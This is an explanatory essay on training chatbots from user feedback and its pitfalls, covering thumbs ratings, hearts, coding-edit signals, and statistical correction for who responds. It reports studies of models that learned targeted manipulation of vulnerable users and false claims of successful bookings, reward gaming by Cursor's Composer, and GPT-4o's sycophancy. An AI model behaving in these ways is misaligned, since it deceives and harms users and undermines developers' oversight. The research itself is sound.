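Users also say what they think without being asked. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) looked for such remarks in a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. One author read 300 conversations, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times, and asked for something missing 24 times. They praised an answer only nine times. This makes sense, because unlike praise, a correction may get the user a better answer.

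The researchers then had a language model search the whole collection. It extracted 173,859 examples but made many mistakes. In the conversations the researchers had read themselves, the model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) matched their annotations, and it missed more than 40% of the real cases. Some of the false alarms were debatable, and the model never confused praise with criticism.

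After training on about 8,400 of the positive examples, the models gave answers that a human judge preferred to those of the untrained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. But the untrained versions had not been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would have improved them. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the largest model on random chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the untrained version 75% of the time, compared with 78% when they trained it on chats that users had praised. Two other automatic judges put the difference at four and six points. The feedback probably helped, but much less than the comparison with the untrained versions suggests.

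Later studies have mostly used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their logs. Estimates of how much feedback it contains vary. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to classify the messages and found that users were trying again with some kind of feedback in 26.5% of them, or 36% excluding opening requests. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 17% of follow-up messages as negative and 82% as neutral. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since Jin and colleagues also count clarifications as feedback. Both papers found that praise makes up less than 2% of follow-ups.

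Peng and colleagues turned these reactions into 186,000 labelled answers and used them to train a reward model without any paid comparisons. On a test designed to catch models that reward style over accuracy, their model chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another common benchmark it scored 86%, lower than most of the eight.

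A few bad labels had a large effect on one reward model. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. A smaller version of their reward model preferred a proper refusal in 28.5% of test cases without the correction and 90.4% with it. However, the corrected model also favoured answering harmless requests less often (72% of the time instead of 97%).

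It is also possible to skip the labels. In Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the model rereads its own answer after seeing the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. For each word (strictly, each token) of the answer, the method compares how likely the model finds it with and without the complaint:

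$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, y_i is the word and y_{<i} are the words before it. The model gives the surplus words a lower probability when its input includes the complaint, so A_i is negative and training makes them rarer. After training on 14,000 conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on each of the five benchmarks. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on one benchmark but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding questions.

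### Is the signal too noisy?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising chatbots for complying with improper requests. Training a chatbot to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore also reward it for complying with such requests.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints is useful for training. They had a stronger model use users' criticism to rewrite the answers criticised, then trained two smaller models on the rewrites. For comparison, they trained the same two models on answers the stronger model wrote to randomly chosen requests without seeing any feedback. Training on the rewrites gave better results in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions. On longer and more complex questions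 it gave worse results in all four, and in one case the score fell from 56 to 32.

Liu and colleagues suggest that users already specify what they want in the complex questions. If a user asks for a plot and then says the y-axis should have a label, a model trained on the rewrite learns to guess at preferences the user hasn't stated. Guessing may make its answers worse when the request is already complete.

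In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the evaluation instead. They planted errors in good answers, wrote the kind of feedback a user might give, and asked models to revise the answers with and without it. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. With real complaints, the share rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

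They then took the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. An AI judge that compared the two revisions preferred the fixed one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. AI judges also scored both benchmarks used by Liu and colleagues, so some of the value of feedback may not have shown up in those scores.

The results with planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong, but the results with real complaints are weaker. An AI model decided whether a revision had addressed the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only slightly with a human's. That test also favours the revision whose writer had seen the complaint. Fewer than half of the real complaints contained anything that would apply to other users with the same question. The rest were matters of personal taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

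Politeness also adds noise. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small models that did tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts their users seemed to like. A separate model read the users' reactions. One version of it mistook polite remarks such as "thanks for trying" for signs of success, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models that used this version performed nearly as well for two weeks as models trained on the true outcomes, but then declined.

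Interpreting users' reactions more accurately didn't help when the users were wrong. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had carried out their request. The model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Real users may thank a chatbot more or less often than simulated ones, but they often can't check its work either.

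### Training on live users

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what programmers do with its suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the trained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Replies also arrived 10.3% faster, so some users may have been pleased by the speed rather than the code.

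The surviving edits are a good trace in Webb's sense. A programmer needs her code to work, so she has no reason to keep bad code out of courtesy. But training Composer exposed gaps in how Cursor turned behaviour into rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

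### Thumbs are a middle case

Clicking thumbs up resembles other user behaviour in that the user is using the product for her own purposes and is free to ignore the button. But the button is also always a request for a rating, and she knows the company will see her answer. She can click out of politeness, or to steer the chatbot towards what she wants next time.

Meta's chatbot lets users attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive one. Only about 0.1% of messages do, but the model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with how often live users gave those versions hearts.

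Meta then trained chatbots to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe, and tested them on live users. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With three times that weight, the rate rose by 28%, or about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The stronger training also made the chatbot say goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to people who weren't leaving. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The hearts were a sincere response to pleasant endings, but the training reinforced farewells as if they had caused the hearts.

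### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings may therefore have contributed to the sycophancy, but we don't know how much, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and had also changed how the model used memory and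 recent data.

The tests before the release illustrate why Webb and colleagues wanted measures with different weaknesses. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and got favourable results from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage. But each of these measures reflects whether people like an answer at the time, so flattery could improve them all. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their impressions were subjective, but their weakness was different from that of the user data. OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers' impressions.

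### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse a drug, and rewarded it for agreeing, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

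More worryingly, when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave such encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked the average conversation would have seen almost nothing wrong, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the problem. Adding safety training, or using AI judges to remove bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

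These users were language models following a script, and the researchers made the vulnerable ones easy to identify by writing hints of gullibility or dependence into their backgrounds. The experiment shows what such training can produce if some users reward harm and the model can identify them, but not how many real users reward harm. Still, collecting thumbs ratings from more users would not dilute the problem, because the model learns a separate response for those who reward harm.

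### Correcting for who responds

Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do are unusual. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 8,000 of them are satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users respond, the developer receives 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. Only 44% of the feedback is positive, although 80% of users are satisfied.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each response by 1 divided by the user's probability of responding. Satisfied users respond with probability 0.02 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.10, so each thumbs up counts as 1/0.02 = 50 users and each thumbs down as 1/0.10 = 10.

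| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Users who respond | 160 | 200 | 44% |
| Responses after weighting | 160 × 50 = 8,000 | 200 × 10 = 2,000 | 80% |

In general, if y_i is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and p_i is the probability that a user like i responds, the estimate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\sum_i y_i / p_i}{\sum_i 1 / p_i}$$

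where the sums run over the people who responded.

The difficulty is finding p_i. The same 160 and 200 clicks would appear if only 4,000 users were satisfied and the response rates were 4% among them and 3.3% among the other 6,000. Clicks alone cannot distinguish the two cases, no matter how many are collected.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated feedback with selection bias on a public dataset. The raw share of positive feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models without outside information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points, while a model given rough information about those rates was off by 4 to 13.

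They write that a developer can get this information from any feedback channel, based on how often thumbs up arrive and by how much thumbs down outnumber them. But click counts are not response rates. In the example, thumbs down outnumber thumbs up by 1.25 to 1, while dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. A developer that used 1.25 instead of five would estimate that 50% of users are satisfied.

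A survey can supply the missing number. The developer could pick users at random, pay them enough that nearly all reply, and ask whether they were satisfied. If 80% say yes, the 160 thumbs up came from a group of about 8,000 satisfied users, a response rate of 2%, and the 200 thumbs down came from about 2,000 dissatisfied users, a rate of 10%. The developer can use those rates to weight later clicks until something changes, such as the design of the button. Some respondents may say they were satisfied out of politeness, which would make the weights less accurate.

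Selection harms training when some outputs attract more clicks than others from equally satisfied users. If dissatisfied users are always five times as likely to respond as satisfied users, the log-odds of a thumbs up fall by ln 5, or 1.61, for every output. A reward model that learns from these odds scores all outputs too low by the same amount, which does no harm. But suppose a warm farewell doubles the response rate of satisfied users from 2% to 4%. The output with the farewell then gets 320 thumbs up instead of 160, and its reward rises by ln 2, or 0.69, although it pleases no more people.

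### Does behaviour show what is good for people?

Critics object that behavioural signals measure engagement rather than benefit. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. For new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day correlated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But a lonely person may return every day to a chatbot that flatters her and be worse off for it. Signals of long-term use would have the same weakness as hearts.

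The best reply is to measure behaviour that depends on whether the chatbot's help worked. If an applicant pastes a chatbot's comments into her notes, she may simply have enjoyed the praise. If she revises her letter in response and then gets an interview, the comments are more likely to have been useful, though her qualifications matter too. With enough applicants assigned at random to different versions of the chatbot, the developer could separate the effect of the comments from that of the applicants' qualifications. This approach works for code and job applications but poorly for companionship, where there is no agreed idea of a good result, so developers would still need to ask people for a considered opinion.

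A second difficulty is consent. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical details and family quarrels, and people who never agreed to let a company train a model on them can fairly object if it does. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also require companies to tell people how they will use their personal data. Unlike the wear on museum tiles, a chat log can be traced to an individual, even without a name.

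A measure can be unobtrusive without being secret. Hong and colleagues used logs only from people who had joined an opt-in programme, and removed identifying details before analysing them. A developer can explain once, in plain language, which behaviour it records and why, and then avoid interrupting each conversation to ask for a rating. But people who opt in may differ from those who don't. Weighting can correct for differences the developer can observe, such as age or type of use, but not for differences in how much people trust the company.

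People who know that their behaviour is logged may change it, which makes the measure reactive again. Music listeners clicked "like" more often when Cen and colleagues told them that likes would count. Jin and colleagues likewise expect users to give more written feedback if they know that models learn from it. They regard this as an advantage, but some of the extra feedback would come from people who want to steer the model, and so would differ from the rest.

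How much this matters should depend on how much effort or harm acting differently would involve for the user. A thumbs up takes almost no effort, so a user can easily give one for strategic reasons. Users are unlikely to keep bad code just to influence Cursor's training, because it would make their own program worse. Many people will also forget about the logging or never read the notice, and most participants in the 2026 consent study did not read theirs. Their behaviour then stays natural, but their consent is less meaningful.

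A company can measure the reaction by showing a random half of its users a prominent reminder that it trains on their behaviour. With about 25,600 users in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 21% in the share who copy an answer. Dislikes are so rare that detecting a rise from 0.16% to 0.20% would take about 176,000 sessions in each half, if each came from a different user. If the reminder changes how often people click but not how often they copy, the company has reason to trust copying more than clicks.
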